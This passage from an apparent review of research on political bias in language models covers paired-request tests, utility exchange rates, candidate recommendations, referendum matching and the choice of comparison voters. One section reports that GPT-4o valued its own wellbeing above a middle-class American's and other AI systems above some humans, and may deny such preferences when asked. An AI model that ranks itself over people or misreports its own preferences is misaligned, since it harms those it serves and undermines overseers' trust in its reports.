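Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one such test, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair might be requests for two persuasive essays on healthcare policy, one in favour of the Democratic position and one in favour of the Republican position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

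A Claude model graded its own company's products, which is awkward, but GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs that both graded, more than the 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. The largest disagreement was about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. The Claude models, Grok and Llama were tested with the standing instructions that their companies give them in consumer products, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

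*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of OpenAI's models with about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. A grader model checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

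The OpenAI models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones, and angry liberal questions had a stronger effect than angry conservative ones. The models may go along with liberal users more than conservative ones, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. The second explanation is hard to rule out because nobody has a scale for matching the anger of two questions about different grievances.

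OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in its political answers. If one response in a hundred were political, the rate among those could be as high as 1%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed 90% of the time. Forum AI counted factual errors and poor sources as well as bias, so the two figures aren't comparable.

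Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test and their own paired requests on newer models. They gave the answers to their own requests one score for even rhetoric and framing ("sentiment") and another for helpfulness.

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, retrained | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% | −5.0 |
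| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% | excluded for refusals |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 39.3% | 64.3% | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% | −8.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% | +3.0 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 treat the two sides almost equally well in Anthropic's test but look quite uneven in the sentiment column. Anthropic's test mostly measures effort and helpfulness, while the sentiment judge checks for subtler differences, such as more caveats on one side. Neither number is wrong, but a company could make its model look more even-handed by reporting only the result from Anthropic's test.

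The scores also depend on the model's version and instructions. Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% in the same kind of test by Phan and colleagues. The model may have become much less even-handed between versions, or its developer's standing instructions may have raised its score in Anthropic's test. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives Anthropic's own figure of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7, five points above the result in the table. When Phan and colleagues added the instructions that Claude gets on its public website, Claude's sentiment score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so it became more balanced partly by doing less of what users asked.

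Even the form of the request makes a large difference. Grok 4.3 had a sentiment score of 47.2% when asked to write a paragraph on how good or bad something was, but 7.2% when asked to "tell me" the same thing. This 40-point gap is wider than any between two companies' models in the table.

### Balanced writing and one-sided choices

A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still choose the Democratic policy in every forced choice. The retrained Qwen model is a mild example. It has the best scores in the table for equal treatment, but its policy position is still on the Democratic side, level with Claude's. Grok 4.3 has the policy position nearest to zero but the lowest score for even-handedness, so a buyer who used the policy ranking to choose a model for drafting arguments would choose the wrong one.

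The two properties are probably related, because retraining Qwen for equal treatment also moved its policy position three units towards the centre. But the retraining could have caused both changes separately, for example by making the model less inclined to take strong stances. The sentiment judge in Phan and colleagues' test also records which side each unequal pair favours, though the percentages don't include this. Counting how often each model favours each side, and comparing the balance with its policy position, would test fairly directly whether its written answers lean the same way as its policy choices.

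Deciding which subjects are counterparts again requires a reference population. Few people would dispute pairing gun control with Second Amendment rights, but Phan and colleagues also pair Islam with Christianity, empathy with logic, and Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a far-right one. The test would penalise a model for inconsistency if it criticised Fuentes more harshly than Piker. That penalty would be fair only if the two men were equally far from acceptable opinion, which the test cannot measure.

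## Whether models value public figures along party lines

A language model could rank Democratic policies highly and still value a Republican's life as much as a Democrat's. Researchers have estimated how models trade one person's wellbeing against another's, and have also asked models which candidate deserves a vote.

### How wellbeing becomes an exchange rate

In economics, the exchange rate between two goods is the amount of one that somebody would accept in place of the other. Mazeika and colleagues apply this idea to people. They write outcomes that give different people different amounts of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one such year is a year in full health). They obtain the utilities from forced choices, as they do for policies, and then fit a curve for each person X:

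$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

N is the number of years, b is the utility of a single year, and the slope a measures how much the utility rises with the amount. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of the years adds the same utility. Setting two people's curves equal gives the amounts that the model treats as equivalent:

$$\ln N_y = \frac{a_x \ln N_x + b_x - b_y}{a_y}$$

For example, two invented senators, Gray and Hill, could both have a slope of 0.5, with b at 0.4 for Gray and −0.4 for Hill. Ten years of Gray's life then have a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 0.4, or 1.55. Hill's utility reaches 1.55 when ln N is 3.9, which is about 50 years. A year of Hill's life therefore counts for about a fifth as much as a year of Gray's.

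If the slopes differ, the rate depends on the amount. With a slope of 0.4 for Hill, one year for Gray would equal 7.4 years for Hill, but ten years for Gray would equal about 131. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate. They express every rate relative to an anchor, a person or group with a value of 1, and leave out anyone whose utilities the curve fits badly.

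Exchange rates are easy to overinterpret because a small slope inflates them. If both senators had a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.5, a year for Hill would be worth a twenty-fifth of a year for Gray instead of a fifth, although the gap between their curves would still be 0.8. A very unequal rate can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one person, or that its utilities depend little on the number of years at stake. If a model ignored the number of years, its slopes would be near zero, and even a trivial preference between two people would produce an enormous rate.

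### GPT-4o's valuations in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans. It placed a low value on Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Elon Musk, among others. In related experiments, it valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. They note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

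Those three names are weak evidence of partisanship. Putin belongs to neither American party. Musk has never held elected office, though he has given large sums to Republicans. Trump is the only Republican politician of the three, and many people dislike him for reasons other than his party.

### Sensitivity to wording

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question inside long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated throughout.

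This is good evidence that the order of outcomes is stable, but a stable order does not guarantee stable exchange rates. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and a translation shifts each person's curve up or down at random by about 0.2. The correlation between the two versions would still be about 0.98, but the gap between two people's curves would typically change by 0.28. This would change their exchange rate by a factor of almost 1.8 if the slope is 0.5, and about 3 if it is 0.25.

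*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found much larger effects in a similar kind of valuation. Researchers offered six models between €0.10 and €1,000 as compensation for an inconvenience, such as lost time, and recorded which offers they accepted. Changing the language of the prompt had by far the largest effect. French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher valuations than English ones, even in a Llama model that hardly reacted to other changes. Asking the models to reason step by step consistently lowered the valuations. Money for lost time is very different from years of life for politicians, but both experiments infer valuations from choices, and the size of those valuations seems to depend heavily on how the questions are asked. A tenfold difference between two people in one version of the questions therefore probably suggests which one the model favours, without reliably measuring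 how strongly.

### Qwen3-14B before and after retraining

Phan and colleagues used the same method on Qwen3-14B before and after its retraining. They tested 14 political labels, from "progressive" and "socialist" to "conservative" and "fascist", with "moderate" as the anchor. They also tested 64 public figures, with the model itself as the anchor.

Their main measure is the distance from equal valuation. If rᵢ is the exchange rate for person or group i, and S contains everyone except the anchor, the distance is

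$$d = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \left|\log_{10} r_i\right|$$

A distance of 0 means everyone has the same value as the anchor, and a distance of 1 means their values typically differ from the anchor's by a factor of ten. The spread is the standard deviation of the same logarithms, with the anchor included as zero.

| Category | Anchor | Distance before | Distance after | Spread before | Spread after |
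|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | Moderates | 1.45 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 1.55 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Race | White people | 1.58 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Religion | Atheists | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

After the retraining, the typical political label differed in value from moderates by a factor of five, down from 28. The typical public figure differed in value from the model by a factor of 15, down from 35. Phan and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement for public figures to a few highly polarizing people who still received low valuations.

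The distance and the spread together also reveal something about the pattern. If n is the number of entries including the anchor, σ is the spread and m is the average of the logarithms, then

$$m^2 \geq \frac{n-1}{n}\,d^2 - \sigma^2$$

For the public figures before retraining, m must have an absolute value of at least 1.3, so the model valued either nearly all of them more than itself or nearly all of them less, by an average factor of at least 20. Presumably it valued itself more, as GPT-4o did. Most of the 1.55 therefore reflects a gap between the model and people in general. The spread is a better measure of how unequally the model valued the figures, and it fell only from 0.79 to 0.66.

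For the political labels, m must be at least 0.9. This rules out a simple partisan pattern in which left-wing labels are as far above moderates as right-wing labels are below them, because the average would then be close to zero and the spread would be at least 1.4. The average label was either well above or well below moderates, most likely below.

A lopsided partisan pattern is still possible. The published numbers would roughly fit if six labels were worth 40% as much as moderates and the other seven only 0.4%. Those seven could be the right-wing labels, but they could equally be the ones many people associate with repression or extremism, such as "fascist", "authoritarian", "religious fundamentalist" and "communist".

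### Party, harm, fame and press coverage

The ratings of "communist" and "libertarian" would help to separate these explanations, because many people associate the left-wing label with mass repression and few associate the right-wing one with it. If harm explains the ratings, communists should rank low and libertarians fairly high. If the models instead prefer the left, communists should rank above libertarians.

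Harm and party are even harder to separate among the public figures. The 64 entries include Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro, Xi Jinping, Pope Francis, Greta Thunberg and Beyoncé, as well as six AI systems and three generic Americans of different social classes. The list is reasonable for testing whether a model values people unequally, but it is badly suited to comparing parties. Phan and colleagues use a better list in their test of written answers, which pairs Elizabeth Warren with Ted Cruz and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. Exchange rates within those pairs would compare people with similar jobs and fame.

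A low value could also reflect a judgment about consequences. Ten more healthy years for Putin might mean ten more years of his rule, so a model could rate that outcome low because of the harm to other people. The same could apply to any powerful politician the model predicts will do harm. The model's political leaning would affect that prediction, so harm and party are not fully separate explanations.

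Some evidence suggests that affiliation matters when the harm stays the same. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Connor Huff and Caleb Lucas had models classify hypothetical incidents. The models were more likely to call an incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim or right-wing than if the perpetrator was Christian or left-wing. In the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish voting experiments, some models supported the same motion less often when a right-wing party's name was on it. None of these experiments measured how much the models valued anyone's life.

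Fame is the weakest explanation. It might affect how much a model has learned about someone, but Biden and Trump are about equally famous, so it can't explain a consistent preference for one over the other.

The tone of what people have written about a politician is a more plausible explanation for how models value that politician. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had models from several parts of the world describe thousands of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then compared the moral assessments in the descriptions. The assessments differed between models from different regions, and within a single model they differed by language. Among American models, the differences particularly concerned progressive values. Conduct alone can't explain why one model assesses the same politician differently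 in Arabic and English, but differences in what Arabic and English writers say about that politician could.

Data from the 2024 election also suggest that models' views of a politician can change. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the traits models associated with the candidates shifted during the campaign and changed when researchers steered the models. The candidates' parties did not change, so party can't account for those shifts.

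*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared daily favourability answers from nine model configurations with five high-quality polls from the 2024 presidential campaign. The models did not reliably track the polls. If press coverage shapes the models' valuations, it probably does so through the particular texts they learned from or looked up, rather than through public opinion.

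### Choices between candidates

Asking a model whom to vote for tests party preference more directly, because the answer always names a side. In the 2024 comparison by Yujin Potter and colleagues, 18 models leaned towards Biden over Trump. The same researchers had 935 voters talk briefly with language models, and according to Phan and colleagues, about 20% of the Trump supporters then reported less support for Trump. Because the 18 models all judged the same two men, their agreement doesn't show why they preferred Biden. The reason could be his party, his policies, his conduct in office or the tone of his coverage, and testing more models wouldn't help to tell these apart.

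Even Grok, which Musk promoted as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, once gave a similar answer. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI...* describes an exchange shortly after the 2024 election in which OpenAI's chief executive asked Grok who would make the better president. Grok named Harris and gave reasons such as abortion rights and Trump's economic plans. Musk replied by pointing to screenshots in which Grok refused to choose. One conversation is weak evidence of how often Grok would have answered this way, but most of the reasons it gave concerned policy.

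The Convovo experiment is a better test of party because the candidates changed from race to race. Across nearly 500 races, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time, even though the candidates must have differed widely in fame, conduct and press coverage. Of the proposed explanations, only party, or the policies that go with it, predicts such consistent choices. The only sign that conduct also mattered is that Grok was more willing to pick a Democrat when the Republican was in a scandal.

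However, many of these candidates are obscure, so a model may have little besides party to base a comparison on. The experiment therefore probably shows party preference at its strongest.

IBTimes UK reports that in a smaller test, Convovo's Tapan Parikh repeated 30 of the races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. ChatGPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three. Parikh concluded that ChatGPT's preference is in the model itself, whereas Grok's depends on what it searches for and finds.

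The conclusion about ChatGPT seems sound, since 24 of 25 choices without search is 96%, almost the same as with search. For Grok, the test shows that the Republican lean depends on the search results, but three choices are too few to show what Grok would prefer without them. Grok may have refused because it lacked current information about the candidates.

Grok's votes depend partly on the web pages it finds, which may help explain why they are so much more one-sided than its policy position. In Convovo's main experiment, 23% of Grok's answers cited the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, and 41% cited Musk's social network X. Parikh also found that ChatGPT searched more often for the Democratic candidate and sometimes overlooked the Republican, while Grok was more likely to search for both.

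*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources that five models used to answer voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races. It found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times, so Grok's sources were not only conservative. Asking for a recommendation may explain part of the difference, because a model that has to name one candidate will probably search for voter guides, and many of those come from groups that have already taken a side.

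### What voters see in their own accounts

Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy studied what voters see in the consumer version of ChatGPT, which Convovo's percentages don't show. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, they had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races send questions from their own accounts. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting contained an outright recommendation.

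The researchers also compared ChatGPT's answers with its memory of earlier conversations turned on and off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party, but only by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. That is too small to matter much in any one answer, but it means a Republican and a Democrat can get slightly different slants on the same candidates. A study with a single fixed prompt can't detect this difference.

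About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users, asking ChatGPT whom the users should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and that most of the matches were Democrats. Before the election, 78% of the answers to voting questions had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI appears to have removed a safeguard once voting was over, although the change to the past tense may also have made the questions seem less sensitive.

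The Democratic majority among those 34 answers is weaker evidence of partisanship than Convovo's 97%, because the users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked who matched it. A Democrat could be the accurate answer if Democratic candidates promised more on that subject. A balanced test would need as many priorities on which Republicans promise more, such as border security, as priorities on which Democrats do.

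### People compared with policies

The votes match the policy rankings fairly well for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 is close to the simulated Democrats on policy, and GPT-6.1 Sol votes for Democrats with or without search. The match is poorer for Grok, whose Republican votes depend on the web pages it finds.

A preference for a party's candidates could follow from a preference for its policies, since the candidates would vote on them. Mazeika and colleagues found that, in larger models, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. Preferences about a party's victory and about its candidates therefore seem consistent, although this doesn't show which comes first.

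The evidence on wellbeing doesn't support the same conclusion. Retraining Qwen3-14B moved its policy ranking towards the politicians' average and also brought its valuations of political groups closer together. The distance between its valuations of racial groups fell even more, by two thirds compared with about half for political groups. The retraining therefore probably made the model treat groups more equally in general, so the two political changes are weak evidence of a common cause. A model that would vote for nearly every Democrat may still value a Republican's life no less than a Democrat's, and the exchange rates published so far can't rule that out.

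## Comparing models with voters

To find out whether a model such as Claude Opus 4.7 is to the left of ordinary voters, researchers need data on those voters. They also have to choose which voters to compare it with, since a model can be on the left of one group and in the middle of another.

### Six possible comparison groups

A comparison with Americans could use all adults, because government policy applies to everyone, including people who never vote, and good surveys of adults already exist. However, many adults have never thought about most of the 136 policies on Phan and colleagues' list. If forced to choose, they would form an opinion on the spot and might give a different one a week later.

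Registered voters probably have firmer opinions than other adults, and in most states researchers can sample them from an official list and check later whether they voted. But registration depends on state law as well as on interest in politics, and North Dakota doesn't register voters at all.

People who vote are the right comparison if the centre means the position that wins elections. But this group changes from one election to the next. About two thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020 and fewer than half in 2022, so a model's position relative to voters could have shifted even if neither the model nor anyone's opinions had changed. Leaving out non-voters can also reverse a majority. If 60% of adults vote, and a policy has the support of 52% of voters but only 45% of non-voters, its support among all adults is 0.6 × 52% + 0.4 × 45%, or 49.2%.

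A company might prefer to compare its model with the people who use it, because they read its answers. Khetan and Khetan cite a 2025 survey by Elon University in which 52% of American adults used language models, so users and adults are different groups. But people choose their model. If conservatives switched from a left-leaning model to Grok, the first model's remaining users would be further left on average, and it would look more moderate compared with them. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* suggests that competition between models with different, informed political views could be healthy, but could also turn into a media system controlled by billionaires. In a healthy market, a left-leaning model might be no more worrying than a left-leaning newspaper.

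Some models also adapt to the person they are talking to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT that its user held either typically Republican or typically Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers for the Republican persona mentioned the economy and local matters more, while those for the Democratic persona mentioned democracy and global matters more. Answers for an account with no stated views most resembled those for one of the Democratic set-ups. This was a small study of an older model, GPT-4o, but it points to a problem with using a single policy ranking, because if a model adapts to its users, its average position in real use depends partly on who they are.

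People outside the United States would naturally compare models with citizens of their own country. Rozado argues in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* that findings about American topics such as gun control don't apply directly to countries with different politics. When Rozado asked models for policy recommendations for the European Union, more than 80% of their responses leaned left, and the result for the United Kingdom was similar. But GPT-4o mini graded the responses, so these figures depend on how one American model classifies left and right. Most chat models emphasized social housing, for instance, which is long-established policy in several European countries.

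The European results also differed between parties and leaders. Rozado had the same grader rate the sentiment of texts about both in 15 countries, from −1 to +1. Chat models averaged +0.71 for left-of-centre parties and +0.15 for right-of-centre ones. The gap for national leaders was much smaller (+0.48 against +0.36), with no consistent pattern across countries. A proper comparison with citizens would need a separate list of policies and a separate survey in each country, which is expensive, and small countries would probably wait a long time for one.

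A single model often serves the whole world, which is an argument for comparing it with people everywhere. But if each person counted equally, India and China would make up more than a third of the comparison group. People in some countries also can't safely tell a pollster what they think. The result could be hard to interpret too, because a model that supports same-sex marriage and private health insurance might be to the left of most people in the world on marriage and to their right on insurance.

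Whichever group a developer chooses, it still has to decide whether the model should share that group's stated preferences. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) borrows a distinction from theories of political representation between a delegate, who does what people say they want, and a trustee, who judges what would serve them best. The researchers simulate votes on American policies in both ways, and the trustee version weighs people's short-term and long-term interests. Comparing a model with opinion surveys treats it as a delegate. For a trustee, disagreeing with voters isn't necessarily a fault, but somebody has to decide when the model's judgment is better than theirs. Relying on that judgment requires a lot of trust, because the model may have a political lean of its own.

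### Matching models to survey answers

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues compared nine language models with the American public and 60 groups within it. They took about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of large samples of adults. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it.

For a question with N ordered answers, their similarity score is

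$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

W is the least total movement, in steps along the scale, that turns one set of shares into the other. Suppose that 40% of the public strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 20% disagree and 10% strongly disagree, while a model's probabilities are 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. Turning the model's shares into the public's means moving 0.3 from "strongly agree" to "agree", 0.2 from "agree" to "disagree" and 0.1 from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". W is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and the similarity is 0.8.

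A model that always strongly agreed would score only 0.67, even though it would give the public's most common answer every time. A model scores higher by reproducing the disagreement among people. This makes sense if the model is meant to represent a population, but less sense if it gives one answer to one user, because a single answer can't reflect a 40–30–20–10 split.

Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' views differed from those of the American groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberals and people with higher incomes. The models poorly reflected the views of some groups, including people over 65. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

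In a narrower comparison in 2025, Fabio Motoki and colleagues gave ChatGPT a Pew questionnaire and found that its answers were to the left of the average American's. Comparing a model with the average American is closer to what most people mean by bias than comparing it with politicians. But the average doesn't show how widely Americans' views vary, so ChatGPT could be to the left of 60% of Americans or of 95%.

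### What readers perceive as slanted

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the models' answers instead of answering the same questions themselves. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, or about 18 each. For each judgment, a person compared anonymous answers from two of 24 models on one of 30 political topics. If the researchers spread the judgments evenly, there were about 22 for each pair of models on each topic.

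Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were slanted towards Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They considered Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. A year later, the Washington Post tested newer models with a different method and also put Gemini and GPT-5.5 at opposite ends.

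The agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of this evidence. Partisans often see the same news report as biased against their own side, so one would expect Republicans to perceive a left-wing slant even if there were none, but Democrats had no such reason to perceive one.

Perceived slant also makes the reference population explicit, because the centre is the point where these readers think an answer favours neither party. But readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for a slant. If the evidence on a question clearly favoured one party's position, an accurate answer could look biased to members of both parties. This problem should matter less for topics that depend mainly on values.

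Readers, especially Republicans, perceived less left-wing slant when the models were given a simple instruction to be neutral. The instruction may have changed only how the models wrote about the topics. Repeating the forced choices with the same instruction would show whether it also changed their policy rankings.

### Swiss popular votes

Referendums show what voters decided rather than what they told a pollster. Barmettler counted how often the models' votes on the 48 Swiss proposals matched the official result. A vote counts as close if the winning side had at most 55%, and as decisive if it had more than 60%.

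| Model | All votes | Close votes | Decisive votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 92.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 92.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85.1% | 69.2% | 96.2% |
| Command A | 79.2% | 53.8% | 88.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.9% | 61.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral Large | 70.8% | 53.8% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 38.5% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% |

Grok's score is low mainly because it rejected 45 of the 48 proposals. Swiss voters accepted 22 and rejected 26, so a model that always voted no would have matched 54.2% of the results. Grok did slightly better because all three of the proposals it supported passed. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it is to the left or right of Swiss voters.

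GPT-5.4's score is suspicious for the opposite reason. It and Claude each matched 12 of the 13 close votes. Random guessing would do that well about once in 600 attempts. The other six models together matched 55% of the close votes, which is close to chance. The text of a proposal contains few clues about whether it will get 49% or 51%, so the simplest explanation is that GPT-5.4 and Claude had learned the results from their training data. The alternative, that their views are extremely close to those of the median Swiss voter, would be a remarkable coincidence, especially for two models from different companies.

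Barmettler tested whether models had memorized referendum results by comparing each model's rate on votes held before and after its release, since a model can't have learned results that didn't exist when it was trained. Command A's rate fell from 80% to 75%, and Llama's from 75% to 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but each model had only eight later votes, so one vote changes the later rate by 12.5 points. Other models need this test more, including GPT-5.4, for which Barmettler reports no such figures. There was little time for votes after GPT-5.4's release, since the referendums and the data collection both ended in March 2026.

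A better test would record the models' votes before each referendum, with web search turned off, so that the models could not have memorized the results. Switzerland has recently decided about ten federal proposals a year, so it would take a few years to collect as many results as Barmettler had.

### Three policies and the American polls

Americans don't vote directly on national policies, so opinion polls are the closest substitute. The polls can be compared with Zhou and Ackerman's rankings from seven models, which mostly put the same few policies at the bottom.

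Five of the models gave their lowest ranking to a nationwide ban on abortion at all stages. In an April 2024 Pew survey, 8% of American adults said abortion should be illegal in all cases, so the models agree with a very large majority on this policy. Their position is left-leaning in the sense that Democrats share it, but most Republicans do too.

Six of the seven models ranked expanding the death penalty among the three worst policies. In October 2024, Gallup found that 53% of adults favoured the death penalty for murder. Gallup didn't ask about expansion, so the poll doesn't show that the models disagree with the public about that. But a model that ranks expansion that low would probably also favour abolition, which is one of the policies in *Utility Engineering* and a minority position among adults.

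In Gallup's June polls, 53% of adults supported expanding the border wall in 2024 and 45% did in 2025. A model that opposed the wall throughout would have moved from the minority to the majority without changing its answer. However, the models ranked a policy that combines a wall with mass deportation. Support for mass deportation was 47% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, and support for both parts together can't have been higher, so the combination lacked a majority in both years. Opinion may have changed again since then.

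The rankings are also hard to compare with polls because polls measure whether people support a policy, while a ranking shows only whether a model prefers it to other policies. A model that approved of all 136 policies could produce the same ranking as one that approved of none. Adding an option such as "keep the current law" for each subject would solve this. The model would support every policy it ranked above that option, and the result could be compared with an ordinary poll.

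### Majorities, averages and medians

Even if we had perfect polls on every policy, "the voters' position" could mean at least three things. The table shows how five hypothetical voters view three left-wing policies.

| Voter | Higher minimum wage | Public health insurance | Carbon tax | Policies supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Emil | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Faye | no | no | yes | 1 |
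| Gus | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Hana | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Each policy has the support of three of the five voters, so a model that followed the majority on every issue would support all three policies. The average voter supports 1.8 policies, slightly left of the halfway point of 1.5, but the median voter supports only one and is therefore right of centre. The model that follows every majority agrees completely with Gus and Hana but disagrees with each of the other three voters on two of the three policies. This is an example of Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters are in the minority on most issues.

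A policy plot with its zero at the average ranking uses the second of these standards. The median is a better guide to elections if politics has only one dimension, because a candidate at the median voter's position can't lose a two-way race to a candidate at any other position. With more dimensions, there may be no position that is unbeatable in this way.

Majority preferences between pairs of policies can even form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A utility model fitted to the pooled answers would give all three policies the same utility, as if the voters were indifferent. It would be better to estimate each voter's position first, then report where the model falls among them.

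### Real people choosing between policies

To learn how people weigh policies against each other, the political scientists John Sides, Chris Tausanovitch and Lynn Vavreck ran surveys before the 2020 election that asked Americans to choose between two randomly generated packages of policies. If people choose 58% of the packages that include a border wall and 44% of those that exclude one, the 14-point difference measures how much the wall matters to their choices, which a yes-or-no poll can't measure.

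The data used by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia are closer still to the models' task, because people chose between single proposals. The Chilean source contains about three million choices that 48,000 participants made between proposals from a list of 90. Participants who met the study's basic requirements made an average of 73 choices each. So some voters will answer dozens of these questions, though not the thousands that researchers put to a language model.

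For their main analysis, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia used 20 choices from each of 1,991 Chilean adults. They estimated each proposal's popularity from the first 18 and predicted the last two. Popularity alone predicted 67.9% of these choices, and adding demographic details raised this to 68.7%. Even a language model that shared the Chilean participants' overall ranking would therefore have disagreed with about a third of their individual choices. By contrast, Zhou and Ackerman could predict about 92% of a language model's policy choices from its own ranking. Part of the difference must come from disagreement among people, and part from individuals who would have answered differently on another day. Separating the two would require asking people some of the questions twice.

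These data also support the idea that ordinary people's views are less consistently left or right than politicians' views. Of the 1,991 Chileans, 42% placed themselves at the exact midpoint between left and right. Among the others, predictions based on policy choices and demographic details identified the correct side 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the larger group. A questionnaire with more than twenty choices would probably do better, but twenty would be enough to tell the simulated Ted Cruz from the simulated Bernie Sanders.

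The participants were volunteers who found the platforms online, so they don't represent their countries. Two thirds of the Chileans in the sample were men. Weighting can make the two groups equal by counting each woman about 1.5 times and each man about 0.76 times. But it can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded. People who volunteer to compare dozens of policies are probably more interested in politics than others of the same age and sex.

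The French and Brazilian files always list the chosen proposal first, so they don't show which one the participant saw first. Researchers therefore can't use them to check whether people, like language models, tend to favour proposals in a particular position.

None of these data sets includes choices by both American voters and language models on the same pairs of policies. A study could collect them using Phan and colleagues' list and question verbatim. The list has 9,180 possible pairs, but each participant would need to see only a few. If 3,000 adults each judged 20 random pairs, the study would collect 60,000 choices, and each policy would appear in about 880 of them.

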